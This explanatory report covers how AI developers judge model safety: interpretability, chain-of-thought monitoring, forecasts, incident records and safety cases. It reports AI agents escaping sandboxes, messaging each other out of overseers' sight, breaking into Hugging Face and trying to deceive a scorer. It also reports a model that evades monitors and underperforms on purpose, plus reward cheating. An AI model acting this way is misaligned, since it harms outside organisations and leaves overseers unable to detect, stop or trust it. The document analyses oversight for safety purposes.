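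Anthropic has used interpretability to learn things about its models that it would otherwise have had to guess, but it gives other reasons for changing its risk rating and restricting access. The troubling finding about Mythos 5 did not prevent a release. That may have been the right decision, since the actions could be rare or the safeguards adequate. But unless a company states in advance which findings would make it delay a release, outsiders cannot tell whether the examination could have changed the decision.

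### Reading what the model writes to itself

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. If the coding agent writes that it will change the test because the test keeps failing, the monitor can spot the problem without a sparse autoencoder.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down some of its steps, so important information is likely to appear in the text. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that a monitor misses any reasoning that never reaches the text. It adds that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may only reflect shared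 assumptions. Written reasoning also might not last as a source of evidence. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that described the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

OpenAI reported on 3 September that written reasoning, or chain of thought, had become less informative in GPT-6 Astra. The company measures monitorability, the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI ran some tests without interfering and others in which it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier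 models, and a lower level than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. This makes monitoring harder, because a model with that control can leave out anything that would reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI had earlier been reassured by its finding that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of this control, up from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

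When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying evidence comes from tests of this kind. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

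That last figure is difficult to interpret if the flags depend on the chain of thought. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of serious misbehaviour by an old model and 40 per cent by a new one. The number of flags will fall by half even if the two models misbehave equally often. The detection rate should fall less if the monitor also checks the model's actions, and OpenAI's internal monitoring covers both the chain of thought and actions. Still, a company has to know the detection rate for each model before it can treat fewer flags as evidence of better behaviour.

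Part of the concern is Astra's design. An ordinary model passes its activations through each layer once for every token it writes. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which sends them through some layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune, for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because other companies might copy the design and take it further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If the design is as efficient as reported, a company that keeps its model readable may have higher costs than a rival that does not.

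OpenAI still released Astra. It extended its monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, and concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported similar findings about Mythos 5.1, which was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

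### How reliable interpretability could become

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually provide something like a brain scan for models. Before a release, a developer would look for tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses in the safeguards and many other problems, then fix what it found and scan again. In April 2025 he announced Anthropic's goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His strong bet, however, was only that the scan would work within five to ten years, and he thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, warns in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* that this gap will put policymakers in a difficult position.

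Nanda (2025) replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once shared the view that interpretability was the realistic way to make powerful systems highly reliable, but he no longer expects current lines of research to achieve this for superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method. By high reliability, he means roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

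Nanda argues that people see the flaws in behavioural tests but do not hold interpretability to the same standard. Sparse autoencoders make errors, and he points out that researchers have no ground truth against which to check an explanation. Proving that something is absent is even harder. An engineer who finds no mechanism for deception may have overlooked one, and nobody knows whether she would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to be confident that none exists.

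One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that, to their knowledge, no existing explanation covers more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. The idea is sound in principle, but a company with a release in four weeks could not use it.

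Another reply defended internal evidence. Hidden behavior may be easy to find in researchers' test models because nobody has worked very hard on what those models say, whereas companies put great effort into making their products sound friendly. If so, text-based methods that succeed in experiments could do worse on real products, and internals could be the better guide. *AuditBench* offers some support for the claim about text-based methods, because they lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to question. But the internal tools did no better on those models.

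Nanda's own preference for reading the chain of thought also drew an objection from a reader, who thought the models most in need of control could probably reason in a form people could not observe. Sixteen months later, Astra looks like a step toward that kind of reasoning.

Nanda has since gone further. The podcaster Rob Wiblin writes in the introduction to an interview with him that the most ambitious version of the research Nanda once hoped for is probably dead. An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, claimed that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The averages in *AuditBench* are consistent with that claim for today's tools, but they can't show whether interpretability would find the few faults that every other method misses.

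Nanda still sees this use for examining a model's internals, as one imperfect check among several, especially for systems well short of superintelligence. Its value depends on whether it catches faults that the other checks miss. Suppose behavioural tests and an examination of the internals each miss 20 per cent of serious faults. Together they miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same faults. An examination that finds 80 per cent of faults would arguably meet Amodei's goal of detecting most problems, but it would fall far short of what Nanda means by high reliability. For the coding agent's release, the disagreement between Amodei and Nanda matters less than how many faults both methods miss, which the company does not yet know but could measure by trying both on the same planted faults.

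### What a usable standard would contain

In 2025, Amodei opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internal workings, because it was not clear what a law should require them to do. He preferred that they disclose how they use interpretability. The auditing games now suggest what a stricter standard could require.

The company would begin with a claim specific enough to test. It could claim that when the agent cannot repair a program, it has no tendency to rewrite the test without the customer's permission and report success. "The agent is honest" would be too vague. Before starting, the company should also write down which findings would count against the claim and what it would do about them. Otherwise, with the rival's release four weeks off, it will be tempted to explain away an awkward result.

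The company would then have to state which parts of the model, kinds of task and programming languages it examined, and how much of the model's activity its tools failed to reconstruct. Finding a large number of features is not enough. The 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet may be the common ones, and a tendency to cheat in a rare situation could easily be among those not found. If the company says a feature causes the behaviour, it should report what happened when it weakened that feature.

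The false-negative rate is the share of real faults that the examination misses. To estimate it, one team would plant a fault in copies of the agent, using several training methods, and mix in clean copies. A second team would examine them all without knowing which were which. The clean copies would show how often the examination raises false alarms. If the second team finds the fault in all of 30 altered copies, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the false-negative rate. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 300 altered copies with no misses, and 0.1 per cent would take 3,000.

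As with the sabotage tests, the miss rate determines how much a clean result should reassure the company. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has such a fault, and the examination never raises a false alarm. If the examination finds such faults 58 per cent of the time, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5 per cent. If it finds them 22 per cent of the time, the average success rate on the hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to about 8 per cent.

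These rates apply only to the models they were measured on. In *AuditBench*, changing how the target was trained made some helpful tools harmful, and the main results come from a single base model. Astra shows that written reasoning can become less useful from one model to the next. A standard would therefore have to require new measurements on the model the company intends to release, and on any later version with a different design or substantial further training. Making thirty copies with a small amount of extra training might be feasible in four weeks for this one fault, but a different claim, such as that the agent never sends customers' data to outsiders, would need its own set of copies.

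## Comparing earlier predictions with what happened

A company that has released models before can also check how well it predicted their behaviour. If those forecasts were badly wrong, its forecast for the next model deserves little trust, however good the method sounds. Measurements of an old model may not apply to a new one, but the accuracy of past forecasts is still relevant because the company usually makes the new forecast with much the same staff and tests.

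### How to score the predictions

The company has to write down its predictions before the release, because people who know the outcome tend to think they had expected it. Each prediction needs a range as well as a best guess. Suppose the company did this for its previous coding agent, choosing ranges it thought were 80 per cent likely to contain the true figure. After the release, its staff examined a random sample of one million tasks. The figures in this example are invented.

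| Behaviour | Predicted cases in a million tasks | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a failing test and reporting success | 100 (range 50 to 200) | 140 |
| Deleting files that the customer wanted to keep | 5 (range 2 to 12) | 30 |
| Sending a customer's data to an outsider | 0 (range 0 to 2) | 0 |
| Using a password it came across to enter another system | No prediction | 4 |

The company predicted the rewritten tests fairly well but saw six times as many deletions as it expected. It was right about customers' data, although by the 3/*n* rule a count of zero is still consistent with a rate of three in a million. The unexpected password thefts may matter most, because nobody had designed a safeguard against them.

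Three ranges are too few to judge the company's confidence. If it had made 20 such predictions, about 16 of the true figures should have fallen inside the ranges. If only ten had, the company would almost certainly have been overconfident, since a result that bad would happen by chance about once in 400 times, assuming the errors are independent.

Some predictions concern an event that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. The company can give a probability for the event and later receive a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the agent escapes in one of 100 tests. If the company predicted a 1 per cent chance of escape in each test, its penalties add up to about 5.6. The total would be higher if it had overestimated the risk at 20 per cent (23.7) or underestimated it at one in a million (13.8).

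Surprises can also be used to estimate roughly how many more to expect. Suppose the staff found 200 faults in the sample, including minor ones that are not in the table, and six were the only example of their kind. A rule developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates that about six in 200 future faults, or 3 per cent, will be of kinds nobody has yet seen. At a million tasks a day, that would be about six such faults a day. The estimate assumes that the agent and its work stay the same, so a more capable successor could easily produce more.

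The company should also compare its forecasts with the simple guess that rates will stay the same, which did about as well as OpenAI's simulated deployment for GPT-5.4, and check whether its forecasts are consistently too high or too low. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is checking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one would expect the opposite. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test could help a company choose between two models even though it gave the wrong rate for each.

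The company can use this record to correct its next forecast. Suppose it expects the new agent to do serious harm in one task out of four million, which is within the limit of one in two million for a public release. If that forecast is too low by the same factor as the one about deletions, the true rate is about one in 670,000. That would be too high for a public release but well below the maximum for a limited one.

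### Why a count of incidents is not enough

These comparisons depend on knowing how many tasks the agent carried out and under what conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to show what goes wrong without this information. Companies testing cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. But they chose different vehicles, routes and surroundings, so a company with fewer disengagements did not necessarily have the safer car. Federal crash data may contain several reports of the same crash, and they do not include the miles driven.

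A study of the driverless-car company Waymo did better because it compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. But its results apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove, and Waymo itself supplied the mileage. Lin and colleagues accept that operators often have to be involved because nobody else has the data, but they want the methods used to be open to scrutiny.

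The company with the coding agent should therefore record the number and kind of tasks, the agent's tools and permissions, its safeguards, and the share of the work that someone checked. Without this information, a regulator cannot meaningfully compare the company's incident reports with its rival's. The rival may report fewer incidents because its agent is safer, because it has fewer customers, or because it searches for incidents less thoroughly.

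### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability at cyberattacks, and relied on a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, to contain them. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* says OpenAI assumed the models would stay inside the sandbox and did not monitor such tests by default. But an employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before.

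METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, describes what happened instead. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of parts of the production systems and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

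The report also shows how much evidence against the assumption OpenAI already had:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left one another messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cyber test gained administrator access to a shared internal service | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
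| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service fail | Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. Part of the problem was that the knowledge did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response. When responders repaired the service in early July, these leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. An executive who asked only whether the weakness had been fixed would have been correctly told that it had, without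 learning about the agents' communication.

OpenAI could also have seen the behaviour developing. When it later reviewed the models' written reasoning from training, it found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had all become more common. Training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI also found that the trouble was much more likely with tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible, but they accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, a difference that a forecast based on the average task would have missed.

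The attack happened during testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of it, so a requirement to understand a model before release would not have protected Hugging Face. A company's recorded predictions should therefore start with its training runs and internal tests, where it also has the most to learn from a surprise.

OpenAI argues that customers' agents would have behaved differently. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software in its released products reduced attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This evidence is relevant, but OpenAI gathered it after the event. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough. If an agent did something harmful in one task out of 1,000 without these protections, an agent with them would still do so ten times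 a day when handling a million tasks a day.

Other developers had similar surprises. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions that Anthropic and Meta later admitted to incidents of their own. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company was wrong about both its test set-up and what its models would do in it. Anthropic later raised its risk rating, citing incidents in such tests, as a developer should when its predictions fail.

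### Replaying the incident with new monitors

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and tested it on a recording of the July incident. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents.

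A replay is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the people who built the monitors already knew what the agents had done. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitors are good, meaning that they would catch most new kinds of escape. Good monitors would pass the replay 99 per cent of the time, but poor ones might pass 90 per cent, because their makers had studied the same incident. A pass would then raise the chance that the monitors are good to only 52 per cent. If OpenAI stopped changing the monitors before another team invented an incident to test them, good monitors might pass 80 per cent of the time and poor ones 20 per cent. A pass would then raise the chance to 80 per cent.

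The recorded agents also cannot change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. A successful replay does not show how many false alarms the system raises in a normal week, or whether staff who had seen many of them would still respond quickly. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, adds that the company made the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

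The monitors had a fairer test in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused this kind of training.

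The September result supports OpenAI's claim about detection better than its claim about stopping the agents. Responders would have had 30 hours in July, so a response that took two and a half hours would still have been in time. It might be too late for a model that acts faster.

Catching one escape also doesn't show how many the monitors miss. OpenAI can partly estimate this number. Its first layer of monitoring uses probes, which pass suspicious activity to a reviewing model. Because the company is not yet sure that the probes recognise unfamiliar misbehaviour, it also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity they did not flag. If the reviewer found three serious cases in that sample, the probes would have missed about 60 in all, plus any that the reviewer could not recognise either.

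### Requiring developers to explain past failures

In the comments on *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger suggested a standard based on this kind of record. If AI advances slowly enough, regulators could require the developer to explain each failure after it happens, and might not need proof of understanding beforehand. Hubinger considers it a high bar to explain exactly why every previous failure occurred, and thinks meeting it could plausibly be enough to prevent later catastrophes.

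This is easier to apply than his original proposal, because there is a specific failure to explain. OpenAI's explanation of the goblin habit would do well, since it traced the habit to a particular reward. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. OpenAI attributes it to an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and says the agents broke in to find the solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

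The remedy depends on why the agents attacked. The company could keep solutions off the internet if the agents attacked to get them, but this would leave the main reason for the attacks in place if the aim was to deceive the scorer. A regulator could ask each side what its explanation predicts, such as how much attacks should decline when the company removes the impossible tasks, and have the company run the experiment in a secure environment.

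METR has proposed independent investigations that would go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions investigators would try to answer, including whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a company whose rival is four weeks from a release might have to decide without the answers. METR's own investigation in July and August did not cover the earlier incidents in training, where part of the cause probably lies.

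A duty to explain failures could also discourage companies from finding or disclosing them. METR acknowledges that concern about this influenced some decisions about how to write its report. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour and includes six reports on cases from the previous six months. This gives outsiders more to check, but because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI still has a good deal of choice about what they see.

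Hubinger recognised that some failures may be impossible to recover from, which is the standard's main limit. If the coding agent's weights are public and someone uses them to disable a hospital, a good explanation will not undo the harm or bring back the copies. The standard works only if smaller failures come first and the developer explains them in time.

OpenAI had such failures in May and June. If it had been required to explain how agents reached the internet in May before continuing, it would have had strong reason to investigate the message board six weeks before the attack. The company with the coding agent could adopt the same rule for its tests. If the agent used a password it was not given, the engineers would stop testing until they could explain why and had checked a prediction that follows from their explanation. The rule would sometimes take up part of the company's four weeks,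 and it would not help with a severe failure that had no smaller one before it.

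## Arguing that release is safe, and testing whether the decision-maker understands the argument

The company with the coding agent now has test scores, estimated failure rates, findings about the agent's internals and a record of its own past forecasts. Someone has to turn this evidence into a reason for releasing the agent or holding it back, and a safety case does this in writing. Safety-critical industries used safety cases first, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

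### The parts of a safety case

The writer begins with a top claim, which states what is safe, in whose hands and for how long. "The agent is safe" is too vague, because nobody could say what would show it to be false. The writer then splits the top claim into sub-claims, and keeps splitting until evidence such as a test result can support each one directly. The writer must also justify each split, because the sub-claims can all be true while the top claim is false. This can happen if, for example, they cover three kinds of harm and there is a fourth.

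The writer also lists the assumptions, which the argument needs but doesn't prove, and searches for defeaters. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim. The writer can answer it with more evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. Any defeater the writer can't answer leaves residual doubt, and the decision-maker has to judge whether that doubt is small enough to accept.

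Barrett and colleagues use a common division of these arguments into three kinds. The developer can claim that the model could not do the harm even if it tried (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), or that the model would not try (alignment). The coding agent solved half of the 40 break-in tasks, so the company cannot argue inability. Its clean test results give some support to an alignment argument, but the agent may have recognised that it was being tested. The company therefore has to rely mainly on a control argument.

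### A short case for the limited release

The company's top claim is that the agent will do serious harm in no more than 5 out of 100,000 tasks if the company offers it to 20 customers, for 10,000 tasks a day, and the customers' programmers review every change. This is the earlier limit of one in 20,000, which assumes that the company can notice a problem and stop the agent within two days. The figures below are invented, and most come from the tests in earlier sections.

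The first sub-claim is about misuse. On the earlier estimate, the agent will help with a serious attack in 0.5 tasks out of 100,000. But if each attacker can try 20 times, the figure rises to 6.4, enough to exceed the limit by itself. The company therefore decides to suspend any account after two refused attacks. An attacker with two tries succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent with one, so the figure falls to about 1 in 100,000.

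Faulty code is a larger problem. After 10,000 clean tests, the company still can't rule out 30 serious failures in 100,000 tasks, but the customers' reviewers should catch most of them. To find out how many, the company plants 100 serious faults in code changes, and the reviewers miss five. Allowing for chance, they might miss as many as 10 per cent, so up to 3 tasks in 100,000 would end in serious harm, or 4 including misuse.

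But reviewers read the finished changes and don't watch the agent work. In 30 out of a million tasks, or 3 per 100,000, the company's previous agent deleted files that customers wanted to keep. If the new agent did the same and the company counted this as serious harm, the total would rise to 7 per 100,000. The company answers this defeater by changing the system so that the agent will work on a copy of the customer's code and have access to nothing else.

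| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent helps with a serious attack in at most 1 task out of 100,000 | It carried out 10 of 200 disguised requests | One task in 10,000 is a disguised attack | Attackers will try again | Suspend the account after two refusals |
| Serious faults get past reviewers in at most 3 tasks out of 100,000 | 10,000 clean tests; reviewers missed 5 of 100 planted faults | Real faults are no harder to spot than planted ones | The agent may have recognised the tests | None yet |
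| The agent cannot do serious damage while it works | None yet | The agent can reach only the copy | Other companies' agents have escaped from isolated environments | Have security staff try to break out, with the agent's help |
| The company can stop the agent within two days | A practice shutdown | Someone notices the first serious harm | Customers may not notice it for weeks | Examine a random sample of finished tasks every day |

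The total of 4 is only just below the limit of 5. If the company needed four days to stop the agent, the limit would fall to 2.5 and the case would fail.

The unanswered defeater matters even more. In the worst case, where the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, the company could not rule out serious failures in 2.7 per cent of tasks. Even if reviewers caught nine out of ten, about 270 serious harms would remain in 100,000 tasks. The company has no good way to settle this by argument in four weeks. It can make the doubt matter less by starting with about 180 tasks a day, because even in the worst case it should then expect no more than one serious harm in two days. It could add tasks as real results come in.

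### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an aim that its developer did not intend. They claimed that scheming by the company's model, Gemini 2.5, could not lead to severe harm in any internal deployment at Google. They argued that a model could do such harm only if it were as stealthy as the most capable people and had basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what kind of system it is, can use that knowledge, and can find out how people are overseeing it. If they are right, a developer only has to show that the model lacks one of these abilities. The evidence that Gemini 2.5 lacked them came from proxy tests, simpler tasks that stand in for the real ability.

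Barrett and colleagues report that a published review of this case, led by one of them, found that the proxy tests gave only weak confirmation. They also list specific weaknesses. The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than actual use. The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison was reversed on two of the five tasks. The situational awareness tests included no measures against sandbagging.

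The argument also has a gap, because some routes to harm may require neither stealth nor situational awareness. A model could act too fast for its overseers to respond, which would make stealth unnecessary, or try so many things that it succeeds without understanding its situation. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that the case did not start, as safety engineering normally does, with a list of the ways harm could occur. With such a list, the writers could have checked whether every route depends on stealth and awareness.

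DeepMind presented this as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues think it was a control argument, because it relied on the quality of Google's own oversight. Customers who buy the model do not get that oversight. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, but customers may worry about much smaller losses, since few could survive losing that much.

The coding agent's 20 customers would face the same problem, since each may need a safety case for its own product. In other safety-critical markets, the maker of a component states the conditions under which its claims hold and what the buyer has to do. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, and to supply the model's known failures and test results for an identified version. Developers do not currently do so, according to the paper. For the coding agent, the company would have to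 state that its figures assume two refusals before suspension, a reviewer for every change and no access beyond the copy.

### What the decision-maker has to grasp

Suppose an AI system wrote the company's case overnight from the test records. Even if every line were correct, the case would not show that anyone in the company could follow it. A hurried executive might approve it because it reads well. Barrett and colleagues set out to solve this problem using Elgin's definition of understanding.

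They ask for two documents. The engineers write an Understanding Basis, which contains the safety case and explains why the understanding behind it is good enough for this particular decision. To write it, the engineers check that the evidence supports the claims and that every simplification is true enough for the purpose. They compare the case with outside sources and explain any surprising differences. They also look for signs that the case is coherent only because someone left out an awkward fact, played down a disagreement or defined the system too narrowly.

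The decision-maker writes the second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims to understand enough to make the decision. For the coding agent, she has to show that she understands four things well enough: the safety case, the agent together with its customers and reviewers, the decision to begin a limited release and what follows if it is wrong, and the choice of this decision over the alternatives. Barrett and colleagues treat the last as a condition on the rest. The executive might understand every detail of the limited release and still have asked the wrong question, for example if a version that only suggests changes would have satisfied the same customers at far less risk.

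For each of the four, she should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. These questions would test her on the safety case:

| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | How do 10,000 clean tests lead to a figure of 3 in 100,000? | The tests leave room for 30 serious failures, and reviewers may miss a tenth of them |
| Explain | Why must customers review every change? | Without review, the possible rate of serious harm would be at least six times the limit |
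| Predict | What if stopping the agent takes four days? | The limit halves, and the case fails |
| Challenge | Which assumption is the weakest? | That the agent behaves in tests as it does in use |
| Revise | What would a public release require? | A rate of harm 100 times lower, without relying on customers to review the changes |

An executive who had memorised a summary could probably answer the second question, but would struggle with the third if nobody had warned her about it. Barrett and colleagues also suggest having the decision-maker defend the case without an AI system's help, and giving her a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw to see whether she finds it. If something about the case makes her uneasy, she should record that and investigate. If she is still uneasy after investigating, that counts as a defeater.

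Where she defers to her engineers, she has to mark the place and say why she trusts them. In a register, she lists what she does not understand and answers two questions about each entry: how well she grasps it, and whether the decision depends on it. The executive's register might include these entries:

| What she does not fully understand | Her grasp of it | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
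|---|---|---|---|
| How the network works out a repair | None | No, because reviewers judge the repair itself | Records the gap and proceeds |
| How security staff tested the agent's isolated environment | Its role only | Yes | Defers to them, because the people who tried to break out had not built the environment and reported every attempt |
| Whether the agent recognised the 10,000 tests | Partial | Yes | Limits the release to 180 tasks a day, because her engineers do not know either |

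The executive might have to change her first answer from "no" to "yes" if the company were considering a public release, because many customers would then accept repairs without reading them. The third entry shows that deferring to her engineers is useful only when they have the understanding she lacks.

### How the method fared in two trials

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, spent 12 weeks playing the expert who writes the case and the executive who has to rely on it.

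The team first hoped to build on DeepMind's safety case, but found defeaters it could not answer. It examined four simplifications in that case that might be true enough for RobotCorp. Three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the team replaced the fourth with a new argument. The team then narrowed the plan from general use in the company to use by product developers, and added physical limits on the robots that no software could override. It also designed checks on the agent's code, including review by two people who would read a change before seeing the agent's explanation of it.

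Even so, the team could not justify deployment, so it considered instead whether RobotCorp should pay for more safeguards and evidence. Barrett and colleagues consider this the trial's main success because trying to show that they understood the system led them to change both the system and the decision.

A comparison with official British guidance on human insiders also revealed dangers the team had not considered, such as that the agent might manipulate employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems. The trial also raised the danger that an agent could influence the argument for its own safety. A coding agent writes tests and descriptions of its changes, and these can end up as evidence. The team's rule was to give such material no weight unless someone had independently established the same point. The company with the coding agent would need this rule if it let the agent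 help write the safety case.

RobotCorp's numbers are less convincing. The top claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months would be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team allotted half of this permitted risk to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming. It left malice and mistakes to other safety cases outside the project, so its own case covered only a quarter of the permitted risk. The team acknowledges that its paper does not derive the target.

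Nobody could confirm the remaining figure, 1 in 40,000, by observation, because the 3/*n* rule would require 120,000 three-month periods without unacceptable harm. RobotCorp would instead have to multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Two safeguards that each fail once in 200 times would be enough if they failed independently, but if the same trick defeats both, the chance of failure is still 1 in 200. The team recorded a defeater of this kind against its code checks and did not resolve it. Most of the evidence for the new safeguards was still "to be gathered".

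For the second trial, Barrett and colleagues sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Here the writer of a safety case has no particular system to measure, so the argument has to cover a whole category of future systems and rest largely on theory. The method still helped the team find the less well justified parts of the book's argument. Barrett and colleagues add that finding that people cannot understand a very advanced system may itself be useful. In the register's terms, if the decision depends on a gap that nobody can fill, that gap is a reason not to go ahead.

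The team designed tests of personal understanding for all four objects and all five abilities, but nobody took them. So there is no evidence yet that an executive who passes will make better decisions than one who fails, or that a busy executive would find the time to take them. No second team wrote an ordinary safety case for comparison in the trial, so a good conventional review might have led to the same changes. Writing the statements did lead team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case themselves.

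Researchers could test the method much as they test auditors of models. They could plant a serious flaw in a safety case, give the case to executives, and see whether those who do well on the questions are more likely to find the flaw. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will matter most.

They also leave open how deference should work in a large organisation, where a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of the first three has a 90 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the next person understands, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. The executive could shorten the chain by asking the engineers a few of her questions directly.

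### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

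The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend checking training data both by hand and with AI agents, and penalising models that exploit the tests. They also say developers should track how often a model recognises a test and set a level at which training must stop. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write what the graders reward. To preserve evidence, developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

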